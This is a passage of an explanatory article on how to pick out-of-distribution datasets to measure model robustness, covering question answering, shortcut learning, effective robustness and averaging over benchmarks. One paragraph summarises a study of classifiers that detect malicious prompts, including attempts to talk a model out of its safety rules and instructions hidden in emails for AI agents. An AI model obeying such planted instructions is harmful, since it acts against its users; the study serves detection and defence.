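# Choosing out-of-distribution benchmarks as a proxy for robustness: one well-selected dataset or an average over many?

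## What can a dataset from another source tell you about a model's robustness?

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on some examples of a task and test it on others that they set aside beforehand. These test examples are *in-distribution* (ID) data, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. A high ID score is evidence only that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, while most users have data of some other kind.

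Question answering is a convenient running example. In 2016, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which consists of Wikipedia paragraphs and questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about them. For each question, the model has to mark the stretch of words in the paragraph that answers it. Held-out SQuAD questions are an in-distribution (ID) test for a model trained on SQuAD. Questions about newspaper articles are an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test for that model, because the task is the same but the text comes from a different source. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Here the shift is from encyclopedia prose to news prose, but it could also be in who wrote the questions or how long the answers are. Whether a dataset is ID or OOD depends on the training set,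 so a news dataset that is OOD for a model trained on Wikipedia is ID for a model trained on news.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure used to build SQuAD, whose questions are based on Wikipedia, with New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then scored over 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. Their main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a correct one. On average the models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. A fourth new test set, drawn from Wikipedia again, moved scores by only 1.5 points on average, so the change of question writers explains little of the larger losses. Three of the researchers also answered the questions themselves and lost 0.1 points on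 the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so the new questions were not much harder for a careful reader.

*Robustness* is a model's ability to maintain its performance under shifts like these, including shifts nobody has collected data for yet. An OOD dataset measures performance under one shift.

### Shortcuts, proxies and criteria

A common reason models fail where people do not is that they rely on a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the stock example of an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because grass was a good enough clue in training. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always sat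 at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position and ignored shape. More ID testing would not have revealed this, since the layout held in every ID image.

SQuAD has shortcuts too. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) test models for seven of them in *Think Twice*. For instance, a model can favour words that appear near words from the question, look for the answer in the first two sentences of the passage, or keep its answers to a few words. If the question begins with "who" and the passage names only one person, the model can return that name without using much else in the text.

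An OOD dataset reveals these shortcuts only if they fail on it, and they may not. People who write questions about news articles, for example, may also prefer short answers and reuse the passage's wording. A model that relies more on these shortcuts can then get a higher OOD score than another model while being less robust. Mikula and colleagues found signs of this. In many cases, a training method that reduced a model's reliance on a known shortcut also lowered its OOD scores, while stronger reliance sometimes came with large OOD gains.

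An OOD score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for robustness. To find out whether it is a good one, researchers need a *criterion*, an independent measure of robustness to compare it with. Without a criterion the argument is circular, because checking one OOD dataset against the average of several others shows only that it resembles them, including in any shortcuts they share.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) uses reliance on known shortcuts as its criterion for robustness. For each shortcut, it splits SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, then computes the relative fall in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that gets 80% right in the first group and 60% in the second has a relative fall of 25%. The criterion covers only shortcuts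 already found, so a model could pass on all of them and fail for some other reason. But it doesn't depend on the OOD datasets being examined, which is the property a criterion most needs.

### Ranking models, picking one, and estimating the loss

Whether a dataset is a good proxy depends on what the proxy is for. A researcher comparing training methods needs it to rank many models in roughly the right order. A company that will deploy a single model only needs it to identify the best one. Someone deciding whether to deploy any model needs it to predict how much accuracy will be lost in use. A dataset can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, as a few of the F1 scores from Miller and colleagues show.

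| Model | SQuAD (ID) | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 84.4 | 79.0 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 |

Suppose you have only the SQuAD scores and want to predict performance on the New York Times. Over the whole collection of models the ordering comes out well: a straight line relates the two sets of scores with an R² of 0.97, where R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The choice of a winner comes out badly. XLNet is first on SQuAD and 34th of 104 on the New York Times, nine points behind Delphi, which leads there. (XLNet's failure is a strange one. Its exact-match score, which counts only answers that are right word for word, fell by about 40 points while F1 fell by about 10, so many of its wrong answers must still have overlapped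 the right ones.)

The New York Times scores put the five models in the table in the same order as the Reddit scores, with Delphi first. They are a poor guide to the size of the loss, though, because scores fall by about 4 points on the New York Times and by an average of 14 on Reddit. Štefánik and colleagues found that the ranking from NewsQA, a set of questions on CNN articles, agreed well with their criterion overall but had a shortcut-prone model at the top.

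For ranking, the usual measure of agreement is *Kendall's tau*. Take every possible pair of models and ask whether the two lists put that pair in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models from the table are enough to see it work:

- SQuAD order: XLNet, SpanBERT, BERT-Large, BiDAF.
- New York Times order: SpanBERT, BERT-Large, XLNet, BiDAF.

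Four models make six pairs. The lists disagree on XLNet against SpanBERT and on XLNet against BERT-Large, and agree on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs on which the lists agree, which here is two thirds. With so few models the measure is coarse, since reversing the order of one pair in one list moves it by a third. It also gives the same weight to a mix-up at the top of the list as to one at the bottom, so a fairly high tau doesn't guarantee that the proxy ranks the best model first.

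The Pearson correlation, also on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. For the same four models it is 0.88, much higher than 0.33. The high value is almost entirely due to BiDAF, an older model that scores far below the others on both tests. Without BiDAF, the correlation among the remaining three is about −0.5. Models that range from very weak to very strong will tend to produce a high Pearson correlation, even when the proxy cannot distinguish between the few models that anyone would consider using.

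### Accuracy on the line

The close fit between SQuAD and New York Times scores is part of a much wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy, and for many shifts the points fell close to a line. Among 1,060 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, ID accuracy predicted accuracy on a re-collected version of the test set with an R² of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. Models mostly fell on the same line whether they used old or new methods and whether they were trained for a long or short time. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. It has exceptions, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*,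 find more of them within datasets that appear to follow the pattern as a whole.

A model on the line usually still loses accuracy out of distribution, because the line usually runs below the diagonal where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. But you can predict the size of the loss from the model's ID accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also give a toy model of how such a line can arise. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points in a space of *d* dimensions, with a classifier that draws a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. Then, with high probability,

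Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100% so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. The proof needs the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear. Real images are not round clouds, so this is an illustration more than an explanation, but it does suggest where to look for OOD data that adds something: among shifts that bear on what the models have actually learned.

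If most models sit on a line, the interesting ones sit off it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already given this idea a formula. They define *effective robustness* as

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(*x*) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with ID accuracy *x*. Their example has two models. Model A goes from 0.80 on the standard test to 0.75 on the shifted one, and model B from 0.90 to 0.76. By raw OOD accuracy B is slightly ahead. Suppose, to put numbers on the line, that ordinary models with ID accuracy of 0.80 reach 0.68 on the shifted data and those with 0.90 reach 0.79. A is then 0.07 above the line and B is 0.03 below it. B's small lead comes from being a better model in general, and A copes better with the shift.

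Delphi is a real example of a model above the line. It scores within a tenth of a point of SpanBERT on SQuAD but 2.6 points higher on Reddit. XLNet scores slightly higher than either model on SQuAD but is well below the line on both Reddit and the New York Times.

Effective robustness is no substitute for accuracy. Someone choosing between A and B for use on the shifted data should still take B, which is slightly more accurate there. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist tiny deliberate distortions were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of near-identical video frames. But among models built on one standard network, ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

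The result also depends on which test counts as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on two image collections, ImageNet and YFCC. Models trained on either collection looked more robust when the other supplied the ID test. In general, a model tends to look robust when the ID test doesn't match its training data. That casts some doubt on Delphi's apparent robustness, because Delphi was trained on five other question-answering datasets besides SQuAD. It may sit above the line partly because its SQuAD score understates how much it has learned.

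ID accuracy is easy to measure because the held-out data already exists. If it predicts the scores on an OOD dataset almost perfectly, running that dataset adds almost nothing to the ranking of models, however different its source may look. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 question-answering models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets and found that in many cases ID performance alone determined OOD performance. The clearest exceptions were models prompted with few or no SQuAD examples.

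An OOD dataset is worth using to rank or pick models only if it agrees with the robustness criterion better than ID accuracy, here the plain SQuAD score, does. Estimating how much performance models lose requires OOD data even when ID and OOD scores fall on a perfect line, because the line's height and slope can't be determined from ID data alone. In the SQuAD study, one extra F1 point on Wikipedia went with about one extra point on the New York Times and 1.36 on Amazon reviews.

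## How do researchers pick their out-of-distribution datasets?

Researchers seldom check an OOD dataset against a robustness criterion before they use it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, reviewed earlier studies of five language tasks and concluded that most benchmark builders had picked datasets at random or by popularity. Some teams avoid the choice by using each of their datasets as the test set in turn. A few, including Yuan and colleagues, write down selection rules before choosing.

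### Reusing earlier datasets

The easiest OOD dataset to use is one that an earlier paper used. Nine of the studies that Yuan and colleagues list are about sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. Seven of the nine use both SST and IMDb (one study uses edited versions), although both datasets consist of movie reviews. In question answering, the organisers of a 2019 competition collected SQuAD and five other datasets and converted them all to one format. A 2022 study then trained on SQuAD and tested on the same five.

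Reuse makes scores comparable between papers, but a popular dataset can be a poor proxy for robustness. Štefánik and colleagues found that the datasets question-answering researchers have reused differ greatly in how well they expose shortcuts. A dataset can also stop being OOD as training data changes. ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur and similar damage, was a fair test for models trained on clean photographs. Today's models are trained on images scraped from the web, including many blurred and compressed ones, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces the old distortions with six new kinds.

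When there is no shared collection of datasets, each team tends to assemble its own. *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) surveyed 16 papers on using *probes* (small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input) to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. Thirteen of the papers included an OOD test, and no two used the same combination of OOD datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether one probe is more robust than another.

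Nearly all of the 13 papers used at least three OOD datasets, but these didn't always cover more than one type of shift. Stacey and colleagues distinguish three types: training on a mix of datasets with one left out for testing, training on a single other dataset for the same task, and training only on different tasks, such as summarisation when the test is question answering. They report that 54% of the papers tested only one type, but six of the 13 (46%) are marked that way in their table, so "about half" is the safest reading.

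The result can depend on the type of shift. One method in the survey combines a probe with the probability the language model assigns to its own answer. The paper that introduced it had tested it only by leaving one dataset out. Stacey and colleagues tried it on short-answer questions, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It scored 0.58 in distribution and 0.59 with one dataset left out, so that shift didn't seem to hurt performance. When they trained it only on a set of medical questions, it scored below zero.

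They recommend that researchers reuse the OOD test sets of earlier papers and test both a near shift and a far one. This would make probes easier to compare, but it wouldn't show that the reused datasets are good proxies. Question answering has had a shared collection of datasets for years and still has that problem.

### Holding out each source in turn

A team with several datasets for the same task can train on all but one, test on the one it left out, and repeat until each dataset has been the OOD test set. The team doesn't have to collect new data.

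*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduces DomainBed, a testbed for image classifiers that uses leave-one-domain-out testing, where a *domain* is one source or style of data. PACS, one of its seven datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A classifier trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. With ordinary training, accuracy on the held-out style was 97.8% for photographs, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons, an average of 85.7%. The average over all seven datasets was 67.0%.

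The same procedure can choose a model's settings before the final test. The researcher holds out each training domain in turn, keeps the settings with the best average score on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the training and test domains all come from a larger "meta-distribution" of domains, and that the aim is to do well on average across it. This means treating the training domains as a fair sample of the domains the model will be used on.

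Three or four domains may be too few for this method to work well. In their experiments, ordinary training averaged 63.8% when they chose settings this way and 67.0% when they chose settings on spare examples from the training domains. About four fifths of the difference came from Colored MNIST, where the relation between an image and its label changes from domain to domain, so success on one held-out domain was a poor predictor of success on the next.

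Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether these were the right datasets, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as more realistic shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which brings together 29 OOD datasets, still uses the design for collections of this kind.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in an email or document for an AI agent to obey. Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple probes on the internal activity of language models.

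The usual way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. You shuffle all the prompts, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Each part contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so this is an in-distribution test however many datasets you include. Fomin compared cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the classifier sees no prompts from the test dataset during training.

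The score was *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots malicious prompts caught against false alarms. It has a simpler meaning too. Pick one malicious and one harmless prompt at random: AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the malicious one the higher score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The probe therefore put about 4 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order on familiar sources and 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. (Some of the fall may be an artefact. Fomin pooled the scores of separately trained classifiers before computing the 0.912, and their scores need not share a scale.)

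Cross-validation inflates accuracy so much here partly because most of the datasets contain only one kind of prompt. After merging two that used the same setup, Fomin had 17 datasets, six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones. A classifier that can tell which of these 11 a prompt came from can also label it correctly, and a second classifier, using the same internal activity, identified the right dataset 89% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

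The results also varied widely between datasets of the same type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts and 43% of HarmBench prompts. When Fomin withheld both from training at once, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. The two produce similar internal activity in the model, so withholding only one had left a similar dataset in the training data.

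Researchers who hold out every dataset in turn must still first choose which datasets go into the collection and what counts as a separate source. Fomin lists this as a limitation, because if the datasets were built in similar ways, the test understates how much a classifier's performance will drop in use.

### Choosing by written rules

Yuan and colleagues had two complaints about the OOD datasets in common use. Many were too similar to the training data, and many were too easy. They built a benchmark called BOSS, with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five language tasks, and chose the datasets by three principles:

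- The ID dataset should be large and diverse, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task itself. A model that has only seen narrow data may fail elsewhere for lack of anything better to learn.
- The OOD datasets should differ from the ID dataset and from each other in source and in meaning, with at most one dataset per source.
- The shift should be hard. They train a model on the ID dataset, test it on every candidate, and prefer the candidates where its score drops most.

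To measure how similar two datasets are in meaning, they use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then average these lists over each dataset. The similarity score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so identical averages score 100.

For question answering, they chose SQuAD as the ID dataset because it was the largest of the candidates built from Wikipedia, which they assumed covered the widest range of knowledge. That left seven candidates for OOD testing. Their model scored an F1 of 93.1 on SQuAD.

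| Candidate | Where the passages come from | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD Shifts | Wikipedia, New York Times, Reddit, Amazon | 42.8 | 89.0 | Rejected, too easy |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 52.0 | 63.8 | Accepted |
| SearchQA | Google results for quiz-show clues | 69.2 | 37.5 | Accepted |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 73.0 | 74.1 | Rejected, same source |
| Natural Questions | Google results for real queries | 73.5 | 64.5 | Rejected, too similar |
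| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 75.7 | 73.2 | Rejected, same source |
| AdversarialQA | SQuAD's own passages | 96.3 | 51.2 | Accepted |

Yuan and colleagues left out the least similar candidate, SQuAD Shifts, which is the set of new questions that Miller and colleagues collected. The model lost only about four points on it. They kept the most similar candidate, AdversarialQA, which has new questions on SQuAD's passages that people wrote specifically to defeat question-answering models. They justified this exception on the grounds that a dataset built to reveal the weaknesses of SQuAD models will naturally resemble SQuAD. The exception is reasonable, because their measure compares only the passages and what changed was the questions. But in both cases they put difficulty ahead of dissimilarity.

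The similarity figures are a weak guide in the middle of the table too. There is no stated cut-off, and only about four points separate Natural Questions (rejected) from SearchQA (accepted). SearchQA and TriviaQA score 94.2 for similarity to each other, yet the model's F1 is 36 points lower on SearchQA, so the measure doesn't capture what makes SearchQA so hard.

### Is a hard, different dataset an informative one?

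Yuan and colleagues have good reasons for wanting both properties. If the OOD data is nearly the same as the ID data, the test is effectively another ID test. If the shift is easy, models look more robust than they are, and there is little room to measure progress. They also argue that adversarial examples, which people or programs construct to make models fail, can preserve the meaning of a text while removing the shortcuts that worked in training. A model that relied on those shortcuts should do badly.

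A large drop in score doesn't show why the model failed. SearchQA's passages are about five times as long as SQuAD's, which could lower scores whether or not a model uses shortcuts. In a clearer example from sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues chose SST over IMDb because a model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, but 75.2% on SST. Both datasets contain movie reviews, and they are about equally similar to Amazon (33.7 for SST, 36.7 for IMDb). But SST has a neutral category that IMDb lacks, and its texts average 19 words, compared with about 230 for IMDb. These differences probably account for much of the extra difficulty, and would also make SST harder for a model trained on movie reviews.

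Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to online comments from Civil Comments, their ID dataset for detecting toxic language. Models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. The researchers suggest that the better models relied more on shortcuts that stopped working once the comments were edited. If so, a robustness test needs datasets like AdvCivil, because ID accuracy would favor the less robust models.

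Their results for models with no training on the task suggest a more mundane explanation. T0-3B, a general language model, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. With only two labels, 10.6% is far worse than guessing. The most likely reason is that T0-3B calls almost everything toxic, which is usually wrong on Civil Comments but usually right on AdvCivil. GPT-3.5-turbo, a much more capable model, scored 76.1% on Civil Comments and 80.6% on AdvCivil. Someone who saw only the AdvCivil scores would conclude that the two models are about equally robust.

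A dataset can also be too hard to rank models. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model that Yuan and colleagues used to select datasets scored 89.4% on its ID data but 36.2% on ANLI, one of the adversarial datasets they accepted, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. When most models score near chance, small differences between them are mostly noise, and the size of the drop doesn't show which model is more robust. To rank models, researchers need a dataset that separates the robust ones from the others, and they can't tell whether a dataset does that by testing a single model. Yuan and colleagues did not check their choices against an independent criterion.

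Choosing datasets for their difficulty also makes them unreliable for estimating how much accuracy a model will lose in use. Yuan and colleagues' model lost an average of 42 F1 points relative to SQuAD on the three question-answering datasets they accepted, compared with 18 on the four they rejected.

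## Why average over many datasets?

Yuan and colleagues had to decide which of seven question-answering datasets to trust. A researcher who averages over all seven doesn't have to decide. That is convenient, but there are better reasons for averaging:

- Nobody knows what data a model will meet in use. Ten datasets from ten sources are more likely than one dataset to include something like it.
- Every dataset has quirks, such as very long passages or careless labels, that help some models and hurt others. If the quirks of different datasets are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average.
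- A researcher who has to report the average over a fixed list can't leave out the datasets on which a favoured method did badly.

### Does a result on one dataset carry over to the next?

If models ranked in the same order on every OOD dataset, one dataset would be enough to compare them. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) checked whether this holds for images in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine kinds of network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, trained them further on one dataset, and tested them on others with the same labels. They used 36 datasets in ten groups, which gave 172 pairs of an ID and an OOD dataset, and trained more than 31,000 networks.

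For each pair, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between ID error and OOD error, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. They averaged the results with equal weight for each group, because 90 of the 172 pairs come from a single group of simulated car interiors. The average was about 0.49, and no other measure that needs only the ID dataset did better. Accuracy on artificially damaged copies of the ID images came close, at 0.44, but only because it rises and falls with ordinary ID accuracy. After they controlled for ID accuracy, its correlation with OOD error was 0.01.

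An average of 0.49 is far from accuracy on the line, and it combines very different cases. Some groups, such as pictures of office and household objects in different styles, showed a clear trend. In the car interiors, networks with almost the same ID accuracy, usually near 100%, differed widely in OOD accuracy. With wildlife photographs from new camera locations, either all the networks failed or ID and OOD accuracy showed no clear relationship. Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, which happened on AdvCivil, but nobody had built their datasets to defeat the models.

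The relationship between calibration and OOD accuracy also depended on the dataset. A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Better-calibrated networks tended to have higher OOD accuracy on the wildlife photographs but lower OOD accuracy on the satellite images. A team with only one of these datasets could have published its result as a general finding.

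The same study has the most direct evidence for averaging. Wenzel and colleagues held out one OOD dataset to represent unknown future data and averaged each network's accuracy over the other OOD datasets in its group. This average predicted accuracy on the held-out dataset better than ID accuracy did, and it contained information that ID accuracy lacked. They call it the most reliable of the measures they compared for selecting a model.

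These averages often covered few datasets. Four of the ten groups had only one OOD dataset, so there was nothing left to average. Another four had four datasets each, which left two to average after excluding the training dataset and the target. The datasets in a group are also related by design. For example, they may all be drawings and photographs of the same objects, or photographs from the same kind of camera. Future data may resemble the averaged datasets less than the targets did.

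### The same model can pass one test and fail another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tests the question on language models, using natural language inference. The study dropped the neutral examples, so a model only had to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing would score 50%.

They used two families of openly available models: OPT, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and OLMo2, in three sizes from 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on at most 128 examples from one of two large datasets. The sentences in SNLI come from image captions, and those in MNLI from ten kinds of written and spoken English. They then tested the model on the other large dataset and on six more:

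- SciTail uses science exam questions, WNLI asks what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general test.
- HANS, PAWS and ANLI are adversarial. HANS contains cases where three simple rules of thumb fail, PAWS contains misleading paraphrases, and people wrote ANLI's examples to fool models.

The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, for the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. The averages in the last row are computed from the published scores.

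| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Average of the seven OOD sets | 63.9 | 70.2 |

OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than chance. Depending on which of the two you tested, you would think it had learned the task or learned nothing. The choice of dataset also affects which model looks better, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS. The average over all seven datasets is much steadier. OLMo2 leads by about six points and would still be ahead if you removed any two datasets.

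Raw scores can also make OOD datasets appear to agree more than they do. As a model learns the task, its accuracy tends to rise everywhere, so scores on two OOD datasets will rise together even if the datasets have nothing else in common. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used *partial correlation*, which measures the agreement that remains after you take ID accuracy into account. It works as follows:

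1. Save copies of the model at intervals during fine-tuning. These copies are called checkpoints. Measure the accuracy of each one on the ID test set and on every OOD dataset.
2. For each OOD dataset, fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy there from its ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy. The difference, called the *residual*, is how much better or worse the checkpoint did than its ID accuracy would suggest.
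4. Take two OOD datasets and compute the Pearson correlation between their residuals.

The subtraction is the same as in effective robustness, except that the points on the plot are checkpoints of one model instead of different models.

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and two OOD datasets, A and B, using straight lines for the predictions.

| ID accuracy | A: actual | A: predicted | A: residual | B: actual | B: predicted | B: residual |
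|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

Accuracy rises on both datasets, and the ordinary correlation between the actual scores is 0.85. But at every checkpoint the residuals have opposite signs, meaning the model does better than expected on one dataset and worse than expected on the other, so the partial correlation is −1.

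For the real models, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and they were much the same whether the training data was SNLI or MNLI. The researchers conclude that agreement between two OOD datasets depends on the model and its training data, so it may not be a property of the datasets themselves. They recommend using several OOD datasets to support claims about generalisation.

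Some of the correlations may change sign just because of noise. After training on SNLI, all four OPT models scored between 48.6% and 53.0% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When scores are this close to chance, the residuals are mostly noise, and the correlation between them can easily be positive or negative. Results are also erratic when models are trained on so few examples. OLMo2 32B, trained on 128 MNLI examples, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of 24.8 points over three runs.

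The correlations also describe only how one model's strengths shift during training, which is narrower than what most researchers want to know. Two datasets could show different shifts and still rank a group of finished models in the same order. The study covers only one task. The plain accuracy scores are better evidence against relying on a single test, because differences of 16 and 20 points between two finished models are hard to attribute to noise.

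### When do the quirks cancel?

Awadalla and colleagues used an average as their main OOD score. For each model, they plotted F1 on SQuAD against mean F1 over the 15 other datasets, whose passages came from sources such as news stories, product reviews, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters.

Almost all the models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the standard way followed one trend whatever their architecture, and their size made little difference to their effective robustness. Two training methods meant to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, left models on the same trend, as did methods that save computation by changing only a small part of a model.

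Models that had seen few or no SQuAD examples were above the trend, and for GPT models effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. But the models above the trend weren't ahead in OOD accuracy. The best model on SQuAD had a similar OOD average to the best model that only saw examples in its prompt, despite scoring more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

Awadalla and colleagues then looked at the datasets one at a time. Most gave roughly the same picture as the average, but they describe three that did not:

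- On SquadShifts New-Wiki, the new Wikipedia questions from Miller and colleagues, every model scored about as well as on SQuAD. Judging by this dataset alone, there is no robustness problem.
- On SearchQA, gains on SQuAD brought smaller gains than elsewhere for fine-tuned models. Most models that had not trained on SQuAD also lost their advantage in robustness, with GPT-J and OPT 175B as the exceptions. A study that used only SearchQA would have missed one of the main findings.
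- On DROP, which requires reasoning steps such as arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. On this dataset alone, robustness would seem to appear suddenly.

In an average over 15 datasets, each dataset counts for one fifteenth. If a quirk of SearchQA lowers a model's score on it by 15 points, the model's average falls by one point. Averaging also reduces the error from small test sets. The RACE test set has 674 questions, so a model's F1 score on it can have a standard error of nearly two points, but this adds only about 0.13 points of error to the average.

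Averaging cancels out datasets' quirks only if the quirks differ from one dataset to the next. A quirk that most of them share stays in the average, however many datasets you add. Štefánik and colleagues found that OOD datasets for question answering often share SQuAD's shortcuts. At least four of the 15 datasets use Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, and four come from a single project that copied SQuAD's procedure.

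### Less room to choose a flattering test

The best measurements of how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's apparent performance come from outside OOD testing. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) searched for the selection of datasets on which each of 13 forecasting methods ranked highest. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, six methods could rank first and ten could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven could rank first and twelve could reach the top three. They also found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

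The choice of datasets can change which model ranks first, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

Even a larger set of datasets can mislead if someone picks them to favor a method. With six datasets chosen this way, ten of the 13 forecasting methods could each reach the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method for comparing time series, which drops the first quarter of each one and measures the distance between what is left. On twenty hand-picked datasets, this beat the same measure applied to the whole series, but the advantage disappeared over the full archive.

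Fixing the list of datasets before anyone sees the results protects against this. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on choosing and tuning algorithms, recommends established benchmark suites partly because researchers who use one no longer have to select the test problems themselves.

A team can also inflate its results by tuning its method to the test data. When researchers hold out each domain in turn, they train a separate model each time and can give it different settings. If they use the test scores to choose those settings, or to decide which settings to try, the result will be too good. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a team could gain this way. They used two image collections with six domains each, training on three domains and testing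 on the other three. They compared settings chosen properly, on spare training data, with settings chosen for the best test scores.

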